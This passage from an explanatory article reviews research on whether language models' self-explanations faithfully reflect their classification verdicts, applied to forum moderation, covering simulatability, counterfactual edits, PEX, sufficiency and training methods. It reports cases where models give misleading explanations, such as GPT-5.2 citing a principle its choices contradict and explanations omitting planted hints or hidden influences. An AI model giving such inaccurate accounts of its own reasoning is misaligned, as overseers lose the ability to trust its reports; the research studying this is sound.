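The NSG is the net share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. It is negative if the explanations cause more errors than they remove.

The researchers tested 18 models from five families on yes/no questions from seven datasets. Six are tabular datasets whose records were turned into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may be about to leave. The seventh, Moral Machines, has dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the first six, the second input was an existing record that differed from the first in at most two features, which avoids the strange sentences that random insertions produce. The models explained themselves before or after answering, in random order. Five models served as predictors, including four of the 18 tested. The table gives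 the predictors' average accuracy for some of the tested models.

| Tested model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

These rows include the lowest and highest NSG of the 18 models, so every model's explanations helped. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

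For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation in the reply was more useful to predictors than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long. This is compatible with the finding that chains often mention hints that the final answers omit, because a text can leave out a planted hint and still make clear which symptoms or job details usually influence the model's verdict.

### Where the gain comes from

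Part of the gain comes from reducing the predictors' tendency to forecast too many changed verdicts. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change for 38.8% of the inputs on which the tested models kept their verdicts. With explanations, that rate fell by 18.4 points to 20.4%, and overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If the tested models kept their verdicts on more than about 65% of the second inputs (11.9 / 18.4), the drop in false predictions more than accounts for the gain in accuracy, and Qwen3-32B must have become worse at predicting real changes.

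An explanation could produce such a gain just by sounding firm. A moderator who reads "This is clearly a personal attack" may infer that a small edit won't matter, but can't learn from it which edit would. A forum running this test should therefore report accuracy separately for verdicts that changed and verdicts that didn't. It should also include a predictor that always repeats the original verdict, because this is easy to build and may be hard to beat.

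The gain also depends on how accurate the predictor is. Explanations removed about 34% of Qwen3-32B's errors but only about 23% of those made by Gemini 3 Flash, which was more accurate without them. Explanations might help even less if the predictor had been fitted to the model's past verdicts. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted a behavioural model to language models' earlier choices between two options, and it predicted new choices well. A forum with a long record of verdicts could fit such a model and check whether explanations improve its predictions.

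Any sensible explanation might also help, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the three strongest GPT-5 models, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five families, the replacement explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the original NSG.

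The remaining advantage was small but statistically significant in every family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the employee had more education and had been there longer, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction. All five predictors correctly predicted this change from GPT-5.2's explanation, and none did from Sonnet's.

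Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Another account assumes less: GPT-5.2 holds a general belief that new employees tend to leave, and this belief affects both its verdicts and its explanations of them. The explanation would then predict the model's behaviour even if the model had not observed its own computation. The difference hardly matters to a moderator who only wants to anticipate verdicts.

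In the simulation test, an explanation can't improve the predictor's guesses merely by encoding the original verdict, because the predictor is given that verdict in both conditions. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) describes an explainer that encodes verdicts this way, highlighting a comma for every positive text and a full stop for every negative one. A reader could recover each verdict from the punctuation but would learn nothing about the reasons for it.

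### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues list, between 6% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 drove straight on and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Under its stated principle, it would have driven straight on again, whereas a preference for sparing the women fits both choices.

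The percentage probably overstates how often explanations misled the predictors. It counts every case in which all predictors were wrong with the explanation, including any they would have got wrong without it. In some cases, the tested model's answer may also have been too unstable to predict. But instability explains only part of the overall shortfall in NSG. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always knew the most likely answer. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 36% and 35% for the models' explanations.

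Results also varied widely by subject. The average NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (an NSG of −30.4%). On questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested scored 9.4% and 2.9%. Judging whether a remark insults someone seems closer to the driving and stereotype questions than to reading a table of blood tests, so the high medical figures may not apply to a forum's classifier.

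### Edits that the model writes itself

A model can predict its own verdicts, instead of leaving the prediction to a reader. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) use what they call a self-consistency check: they ask a model for a small edit that would reverse its verdict, then have the same model classify the edited text. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for an edit that would get a "yes", it changes the degree to computer science, and a new session then accepts the edited résumé. The session has to be new because a model that can see the request for an opposite verdict may give one just to comply.

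For the parking comment, the model might replace "idiot" with "newcomer". If a fresh session then answers "no", the edit is valid and shows that the choice of word determined the verdict for that sentence. An operator should also compare the edited comment's score with the forum's threshold, because an edit can keep the comment from being removed even if the model still writes "yes".

The 2024 results depended heavily on the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 70B's edits passed the check only on film reviews. When the model instead named the words it needed for its verdict, its explanations passed only on two other tasks, one about whether a sentence follows from a text and one about simple stories. Madsen and colleagues point out that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, since another prompt might have produced a better edit.

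An edit can also pass this check without explaining the verdict. Replacing the whole parking comment with "Lovely weather today" would reverse the verdict but wouldn't show what had led to it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tests whether the edit changes no more than necessary. It found a trade-off between reversing the verdict and keeping the edit minimal. Without further instruction, models made edits that reversed the verdict trivially, and they didn't spontaneously predict how they would classify the edited text. Telling them to make that prediction in their reasoning didn't significantly help.

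*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) likewise found that models often didn't give their edited text the verdict the edit was meant to produce. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on sentiment and on whether one sentence follows from another. The larger models' edits were substantially more likely to reverse the models' own verdicts and to change evidence that mattered. Guiding the edits with a rationale made them smaller and closer to what people would change, but didn't consistently make them more faithful, so a plausible edit still needs to be tested in a fresh session.

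The result of a word-replacement test depends on the new word as well as the one it replaces. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) changes the features that models cite as most important and finds higher necessity scores with stronger interventions. In the parking comment, substituting "saint" may reverse the verdict even if substituting "fool" does not. A forum comparing two models should therefore consider the size of their edits as well as the share that reverse the verdict.

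### How much an explanation adds to the log-odds

An explanation can also fail by supporting either verdict equally well. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, show GPT-4 explaining why a hotel review is truthful and then why it is deceptive, and both times it cites the positive language. Such an explanation gives no reason for one verdict over the other. They define prediction-explanation consistency, or PEX, as

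C(*e*) = log [P(*e* | *q*, *a*) / P(*e* | *q*, not *a*)]

Here *q* is the question with its input, *a* the verdict and *e* the explanation. The fraction compares how likely the model is to write this explanation for its actual verdict and for the opposite one. By Bayes' rule, the same quantity is

C(*e*) = log-odds of *a* given *q* and *e* − log-odds of *a* given *q* alone

so PEX is the change in the verdict's log-odds when the explanation joins the input. If the parking comment scores 0.73 without an explanation and 0.95 with it, the log-odds rise from 1.0 to 2.9, and PEX is 1.9. Under Bayes' rule, the model would be about seven times as likely to write that explanation for a "yes" as for a "no".

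A language model's probabilities under different prompts needn't obey Bayes' rule, so the two formulas can give different results. Zhao and Daumé use the second in their experiments because they consider the probability of a whole paragraph less reliable than that of a verdict. A paragraph's probability also depends on its length. Following earlier work on the weight of evidence, they call an explanation consistent if it scores above 2 and inconsistent if it scores below 0.

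They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to detect fake hotel and product reviews, reaching an F1 of 93% to 94%. The share of explanations with negative scores was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama 2 and 85.6% for Mistral. The paper summarises these shares as more than 62%, slightly rounding up the lowest.

PEX can be negative even when the explanation doesn't argue for the other side. If the verdict's probability is 0.9999 on the review alone and 0.99 with the explanation, the model is still nearly certain, but the log-odds have fallen from 9.2 to 4.6, so PEX is −4.6. Fine-tuned classifiers often give probabilities this close to 1. These models had also learned to judge reviews without an analysis after them, so any added text might lower their confidence. Appending a neutral paragraph of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

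The prompt's wording also affects which explanations score best. Zhao and Daumé compared three wordings and call the scores relatively robust, but for Mistral the lowest Kendall rank correlation between two wordings was about 0.27. At that correlation, the two wordings would put two explanations in the same order only about 64% of the time. A forum could average the scores from several wordings, but it shouldn't rely much on one explanation's score.

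### Other inputs that fit the explanation

Suppose the model's explanation for its verdict on the parking comment is that the comment is disrespectful. The same model may allow "What a silly place to park", which is also disrespectful. If it does, the explanation leaves out whatever separates the two comments. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) calls such an explanation insufficient because it doesn't contain enough information to account for the output.

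Their metric, self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff), uses comparison inputs that the model generates itself. The model first answers the original question and explains its answer. It then receives the explanation in a separate prompt and writes other inputs that fit it. Finally, the model classifies those inputs with the original task prompt, and SCSuff compares the output distribution with the original one. If the model confidently answers "yes" and gives "disrespectful" as its explanation, but answers "yes" only half the time for the comments it writes to fit that explanation, the explanation doesn't account for the original confident "yes".

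This extends the sufficiency test for word lists, which keeps the named words and removes the rest. A free-text explanation doesn't identify which part of the input to keep, so someone has to choose which other inputs to consider. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "It contains the word 'idiot'" may be sufficient in a parking forum, where people use the word for other drivers, but it isn't in a book forum where many comments discuss Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*.

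Letting the model choose the inputs should favour its explanations, since it can add relevant details that the explanations left out. Nguyen and colleagues still found the explanations generally insufficient, and scores correlated only weakly with model size or accuracy. SCSuff agreed with targeted tests, such as planted hints, where those applied. It also doesn't require researchers to guess in advance what might have influenced the model.

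An insufficient explanation may still be true but incomplete. For example, "The comment insults other drivers" could name a real cause but omit an exception for jokes between friends. An explanation that quotes the entire comment would easily pass SCSuff, because hardly any other comment fits it. SCSuff therefore needs a check on length, as do tests that count mentions.

*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) defines "sufficiency" differently, as an explanation's ability to justify the correct answer. An explanation can meet this definition even if the model reached the answer in a different way.

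### Support without cause

Suppose a user writes "Only a genius would park there", and the forum's prompt also includes the line "This user has two earlier warnings." The model answers "yes" with a score of 0.80. Replacing "genius" with "visitor" lowers the score only to 0.79, but removing the line about warnings lowers it to 0.20, so the warnings produced the "yes".

The model's explanation is that "genius" is sarcastic, that the comment mocks other drivers' intelligence, and that mocking people is a personal attack. The argument is good, and when the forum appends it to the input, the score rises to 0.97 and PEX is 2.1, enough to count as consistent. It might even lead the model to answer "yes" for the same comment from a user with no warnings, but it doesn't mention anything that produced the original verdict.

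An explanation that gives the true cause of the verdict could get a lower PEX. "The user has two earlier warnings" repeats part of the input, so adding it might leave the score at 0.80, which gives a PEX of 0. PEX measures how persuasive the text is to the model, and repeating a true cause may not persuade it any further. This is a reason for caution about the preference training that Zhao and Daumé base on PEX.

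Other tests can expose the flaw in the sarcasm argument if they vary whether the user has warnings. A prediction based on that argument would be "yes" for the same comment from a user without warnings, which would be wrong. If the forum tests only sarcastic comments from users with warnings, every prediction based on the explanation will be correct. SCSuff likewise detects the omission of the warnings only if the model writes alternative inputs without them.

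### Why the results disagree

The simulation results favour self-explanations on average, and the recent results on self-written edits favour those of larger models. The results on PEX, sufficiency and minimal edits are mostly unfavourable. The results disagree partly because the tests have different standards. An explanation that removes a third of a predictor's errors has a clearly positive NSG, even though two-thirds of the errors remain. Sufficiency measures whether the explanation accounts for the output, so the same explanation can help a reader and still score poorly on sufficiency.

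Zhao and Daumé's experiments show that the same explanations can do well on one test and poorly on another. In their second experiment, they trained student models to imitate each classifier from only 10 or 20 of its verdicts, with or without the explanations. The students then classified new reviews without seeing any explanations. Explanations generated before any training for consistency improved the imitation in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The largest improvement was for Mistral on hotel reviews, where the student's F1 rose from 55.5% to 66.2%. Yet Mistral's explanations had the worst average PEX of the three models on those reviews, at −5.6.

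With so few training examples, the smaller differences between students mean little, and the fall in log-odds may partly reflect the changed prompt. But a gain of almost 11 points suggests that Mistral's explanations contained useful information about how it classifies reviews in general, even though they lowered its confidence in the verdicts they were supposed to justify. Such explanations could help a moderator learn how the classifier tends to behave, but a user appealing one removal needs to know what caused that verdict, and finding out requires changing the input and running the classifier again.

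## Keeping the explanation tied to the verdict

A forum with a removal threshold of 0.90 allows a comment that scores 0.70. The model's answer for that comment is "yes", so if the forum asks for an explanation, the model writes a paragraph on why the comment is a personal attack. The forum then sends the person who reported the comment a notice that it stays up, with an explanation that supports removing it. The score may be accurate and the explanation may fit the model's answer, but the forum has mistakenly attached an explanation of the emitted verdict to the system verdict.

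A low threshold causes the opposite mismatch. With a threshold of 0.20, the forum removes a comment that scores 0.35, while the model generates an explanation of why the comment is harmless. A better explanation can't fix either mismatch, because the forum chose the threshold and the model's input doesn't include it.

### What to tell people when the verdicts differ

The forum can explain only the verdict the classifier emitted, and label the explanation accordingly: "The classifier's own answer was that this comment breaks the rule, for these reasons." This is accurate and useful to a moderator, who can consider the reasons and overrule the system, but it will probably confuse the person who reported the comment.

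Alternatively, the forum can tell the model that the comment was allowed and ask why. The model will usually generate an explanation, just as GPT-4 generated arguments both that a hotel review was truthful and that it was deceptive. A moderator may want to read the best case for each side, but the forum shouldn't present this text as the reason for its decision, because it argues for the verdict to which the model gave the lower probability.

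The safest default is to report the score with both verdicts: "The classifier leaned towards a violation, with a score of 0.70. The forum removes comments automatically only above 0.90, so this one stays up." Software can fill in this notice from a template, and the notice gives the correct reason the comment stayed up. Explaining why the score was 0.70 still requires a self-explanation or a test on edited inputs. If the score isn't calibrated, the notice to users should leave out the number.

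### A probability and an explanation from separate outputs

The two verdicts can differ even at a threshold of 0.5 if the score and the text come from different parts of the model. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a classification head to Llama 3.1 8B. The head is a small network that converts the model's internal state at the end of the prompt into a probability. When they trained the model only to classify, it lost the ability to write. By the 13th pass through the data, it was producing strings of fragments such as "Pom Pomuppy".

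CLSGen avoids this by training the head and the text together. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 first wrote an explanation and a label for each training example, with up to five attempts. Yoon and colleagues kept the first explanation that came with the correct label and dropped the example if all five attempts gave the wrong label. Llama then learned to write the explanation followed by the label, while the head learned to predict the label directly.

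They tested the method on predicting from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 or 90 days, and on judging whether a research abstract supports a claim about a clinical trial. The head's AUROC was 0.859 for 30-day mortality, 0.857 for 90-day mortality and 0.946 for the trial claims. A much smaller conventional network practically tied it on 30-day mortality, at 0.858, and reached 0.836 on 90-day mortality. Voting over ten answers from the original Llama gave 0.938 on the trial claims.

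The explanations agreed well with the labels written after them. Another language model, reading only the explanation, inferred a different label in under 0.2% of the mortality cases and 4.8% of the trial claims. The written labels agreed much less well with the head's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 on both mortality tasks and 0.87 on the trial claims. Choosing the threshold to maximise agreement on separate data hardly changed these values.

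If the head and the text each flag the same small share of patients, a kappa of 0.61 means the text contradicts the head for about four in ten of the patients the head flags. Yoon and colleagues take the low rate of contradiction within the text as strong evidence that explanations match the classification. But that rate compares the explanation with the written label, and a hospital using the system would act on the head's probability.

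CLSGen changes both the verdict and the explanation. Agreement between the head and the text is a fair test because training doesn't directly reward it, but it measures consistency, not faithfulness. The explanation comes after the head's probability, so it can't have caused it. Training took about five days on four A100 GPUs for the discharge notes and four hours for the much smaller set of trial claims. Reading the score from the verdict tokens avoids having two outputs that may disagree, so a separate head is worth adding only if it ranks inputs clearly better.

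### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

An explanation can agree with the verdict and still omit what produced it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to address this, with a reward based on the phi-CCT. They insert text into a question and record whether the model's verdict changes. The model then explains its verdict on the edited question. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the verdict or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

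The model writes 16 explanations for each question. Training makes it more likely to write those that score above the group's average. Half of the insertions in the data change the verdict, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets only half the points.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B separately on two kinds of insertion, random words and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Each run used 6,000 examples and took about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card. The training questions came from e-SNLI and from Social-IQA, a set of questions about social situations. The table gives the phi-CCT on unseen questions from these datasets and on two datasets not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA.

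| Model and insertion | Same datasets: before / after | New datasets: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 / 0.54 | −0.07 / 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, random words | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 / 0.66 | 0.01 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B, opinions | 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.69 |

Cheah and colleagues describe the generalisation across datasets as consistent. It is substantial for opinions, especially in Qwen, but most of the gain for random words disappeared on the new datasets, where the margins of error are about 0.07. One likely reason for the difference is that a sentence about a teacher's opinion looks much the same in any dataset, so a model can learn to detect it.

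They also suggest that Llama learned a general rule about disclosing influences, because training on random words gave it a phi-CCT of 0.178 on opinions. In their results table, that figure is for the reverse case, a model trained on opinions and tested on random words. Training on random words raised the score on opinions only from 0.038 to 0.057. There may be some transfer between the two kinds of insertion, but not in the direction their argument relies on.

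Their examples also show a problem with the reward. In one, inserting the word "smilingly" changed Qwen's verdict on whether a model posing as a soccer player is "doing a shoot". Before training, Qwen's explanation was that the second statement introduced the idea of smiling, which the first didn't mention. This explained the change well but scored 0, because the automatic check didn't count "smiling" as a mention of "smilingly". After training on opinions, Qwen's explanation used the exact word and got the point. In another example, a trained model's explanation got the point for including the statement that someone would give directions without needing a "tutorially" organised fashion, although it didn't identify that word as a reason for the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeating inserted words more exactly.

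The balanced data also inflates these scores, because the phi-CCT falls when fewer insertions matter. A model that mentions 83% of the insertions that matter and 17% of the others scores 0.66 on balanced data, but 0.36 if only 5% of the insertions matter.

The method is meant to change only the explanation, but the same weights also produce the verdict. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential before training and didn't update these records as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the verdicts drifting towards the old records. They didn't measure the drift or the effect on accuracy.

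There is limited evidence that models trained this way also became slightly better at answering when asked directly whether an insertion had changed their verdict. Training on that question improved the answers much more, but those models still failed to mention the influential insertions when they explained their verdicts. Models evidently need separate training to identify an influence and to disclose it in an explanation.

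### Training for explanations that support the verdict

Zhao and Daumé trained their review classifiers to write explanations with higher PEX, which measures how much an explanation raises the verdict's log-odds. For each training review, they sampled 80 explanations of the model's verdict, ranked them, and formed up to eight pairs of one top-ranked and one bottom-ranked explanation. They then used direct preference optimisation to train a copy of the model to favour the higher-ranked explanation in each pair.

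The average PEX rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. On hotel reviews, Llama 2 rose from −3.9 to 2.7, above the threshold of 2 for consistency. Mistral rose from −5.6 to −0.5, so on average its explanations still slightly lowered its confidence in its verdict. The training data could only come from explanations the model had already written, and even the best of Mistral's 80 averaged −2.1.

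The better evidence for this method comes from a test it wasn't trained for, in which the student models learned to imitate a classifier from 10 or 20 explained verdicts. In all six cases, students that learned from the new explanations had a higher F1 than those that learned from the old ones, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. The largest gain was for Yi-1.5 on product reviews, from 75.5% to 85.2%. The new explanations therefore contain more information about how the classifier behaves, rather than just scoring higher on PEX.

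A generated explanation can be persuasive and still omit the cause of the verdict. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model by rewarding chains of thought that help a simulator predict the model's answers on changed inputs.

The verdict stays the same in Zhao and Daumé's method because the original classifier still makes it. An operator has to keep the trained copy as a separate explainer and needs access to token probabilities to calculate PEX. Sampling also takes significant compute. The 960 hotel reviews in the training set required 76,800 explanations per model, and the classifier then had to score each one.

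### One reasoning sequence for both outputs

A verdict and its explanation can also depend on the same written reasoning. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) have a model write a short reasoning sequence first. The software then sends the command "ANSWER" in one conversation and "EXPLAIN" in another, both of which contain the sequence. Because the conversations are separate, the explanation can't influence the answer, and the model can't invent an explanation to fit an answer it has just read.

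The reasoning doesn't have to be readable. In a fictional mortgage task, it consists of digits such as "1,0,0,0,1", which record four comparisons and the final decision. The explanation restates them in sentences about the loan-to-value ratio, income, age and debt. A forum could similarly record whether a comment contains an insult, whether the insult is quoted, whether the user has been warned before for quoting abuse, and whether the comment breaks the rule.

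Cahlik and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on 2,000 inputs per task and tested them on 200. Besides mortgages, the models had to imitate a formula that classifies lists of numbers and a randomly generated decision tree with seven levels. These are the ranges across the five models when the same model learned to answer and explain:

| Task and measure | Without shared reasoning | With shared reasoning |
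|---|---|---|
| Decision tree: answers correct | 45–52% | 72–88% |
| Decision tree: explanations reach the correct class | 98–100% | 72–88% |
| Decision tree: answer and explanation agree | 44–51% | 99.5–100% |
| Mortgages: answers correct | 81–87% | 97–100% |
| Mortgages: answer and explanation agree | 82–88% | 100% |

On the decision tree, the explanations became less accurate because they repeated the mistakes in the short reasoning sequence. This made them more faithful, since an explanation of a wrong answer should include the mistake that led to it. Without the shared sequence, the model explained the correct route through the tree almost every time, even though its answers were no better than guesses.

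Cahlik and colleagues also randomly changed decisions in Llama 3 8B's reasoning sequences, and almost all the changes appeared in both the answers and the explanations. They didn't train the model to do this, so the result is useful evidence that both outputs depend on the sequence. But the sequence contains the final decision, and the model may copy that into its answer without using the earlier steps. Changing only the earlier steps and measuring how often the answer changes would test this.

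Shared reasoning changes both the verdict and the explanation. It works best where people can write the rule as a series of steps, and someone has to supply those steps for the training data. Shared reasoning also doesn't stop a hidden influence from affecting an earlier step. If the line "Posted by a verified member" makes the model record that a comment contains no insult, the verdict and the explanation will agree, and neither will mention that line.

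### Removing what the explanation leaves out

If an explanation doesn't mention the "verified member" line, another option is to delete the line and classify the comment again. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call this a removal wrapper in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. An auxiliary language model lists the pieces of information in the input, called concepts. After the classifier gives its answer and explanation, the auxiliary model decides which concepts the explanation gives as reasons and deletes the rest from the input. The classifier then answers again in a new conversation, using the shortened input, and explains its new answer. The wrapper returns this second response.

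The method needs no training and works with models whose weights are private. It makes the verdict and the first explanation agree by changing the verdict, whereas preference training changes the explanation.

Luo and colleagues ran their tests on multiple-choice questions with planted hints and on questions that invite social stereotypes, such as which of two people is weaker. They measured causal concept faithfulness, the correlation between a concept's effect on the answers and how often the explanations cite it as a reason. They also measured normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of a predictor's errors that explanations remove.

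| Test and model | Causal concept faithfulness: before / after | NSG: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.27 / 0.87 | −8.3% / 21.1% |
| Hints, Gemma 4 12B | 0.34 / 0.92 | −19.0% / 12.5% |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.6% / 1.0% |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.73 / 0.80 | 5.4% / 4.1% |
| Stereotypes, Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 / 0.82 | 10.2% / 13.4% |

The gains on hints are large, but these tests used questions on which the hint had already changed the model's answer. The method also partly guarantees the gain in causal concept faithfulness, because a deleted concept can't affect the answer. On a third measure, the share of influential hints that the explanations mention, the wrapper scores a perfect 1 by construction. The NSG is a more independent check. It improved on hints, although the margins of error reach down to zero. On stereotypes it hardly changed, and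 the intervals overlap for both the NSG and causal concept faithfulness.

The wrapper cut the number of hidden influences on the stereotype questions from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5 27B, but the count for the 9B model rose from 15 to 16. The 9B model's explanations listed different concepts as influences each time it explained the same question, so the wrapper deleted different parts of the question on each run, and this variation introduced new hidden influences. Answering the shortened question through separate sub-questions reduced the count to 6.

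The wrapper keeps any concept the explanation cites, even if the classifier did not use it. It can also delete something important. Suppose a user writes, "My brother said only an idiot would park there, and I told him to apologise." If the first explanation cites only "idiot", the wrapper may delete the part about the brother and leave a plain insult. Luo and colleagues recognise that removing one concept can change the meaning of the others, but they do not measure whether the new answers are more often correct.

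For moderation, it is safer to delete only information outside the comment, such as the user's status, and to keep anything the rule requires the model to consider. Shortening inputs may also change the distribution of scores, so a forum that acts on the new scores needs to reset its threshold using shortened harmless comments. Each decision takes two calls to the classifier and several to the auxiliary model, which was larger than the classifier in most of these tests.

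### A working arrangement

None of these methods is reliable enough to explain every automatic decision, and most decisions don't need an explanation. The forum can score every comment by prompting the model for only a verdict, then compare the score with the threshold and act on the result. It can request an explanation separately when someone has a use for one, which also keeps the request from influencing the verdict.

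Comments near the threshold deserve an explanation because a moderator may reasonably decide them differently. With a threshold of 0.90, or log-odds of 2.2, a band of 0.5 log-odds on either side covers scores from about 0.85 to 0.94. The band should be at least as wide as the variation in scores between repeated runs, but narrow enough that moderators can read the comments in it. Appeals also need explanations, whatever the score. They include complaints from people who reported a comment that the forum allowed, and the two verdicts conflict most often in these cases.

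For these cases, the moderator should see the score, the threshold, both verdicts and the model's explanation, with a label stating that it explains the emitted verdict. The forum can then use the removal wrapper's idea as a check, without replacing the decision, by deleting any account information the explanation didn't cite and scoring the comment again. If the new score falls on the other side of the threshold, the moderator learns that the explanation left out something that affected the outcome. On an appeal, the forum can remove words from the comment one at a time for more evidence of what the model responded to.

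The forum should store a record of every decision when it makes it, including the comments it doesn't explain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text sent to the model, including template, prefill and account information |
| Model | Exact version, with the list of verdict tokens |
| Score | 0.70, stored as log-odds of 0.85 |
| Threshold | 0.90, with the date and the calibration set behind it |
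| Emitted verdict | Yes |
| System verdict | Allow |

With the prompt and model version, the forum can reproduce the conditions of the original verdict when an appeal arrives weeks later. If the stored prompt lacked the account information, for example, a new explanation could concern a different input. The forum can also use the stored scores to calculate how many past decisions a new threshold would change, without running the model again. Before generating a later explanation, the forum should rescore the original prompt, because a changed score means that the explanation may come from a model that no longer gives the same verdict. It should then add the explanation and its date to the record.
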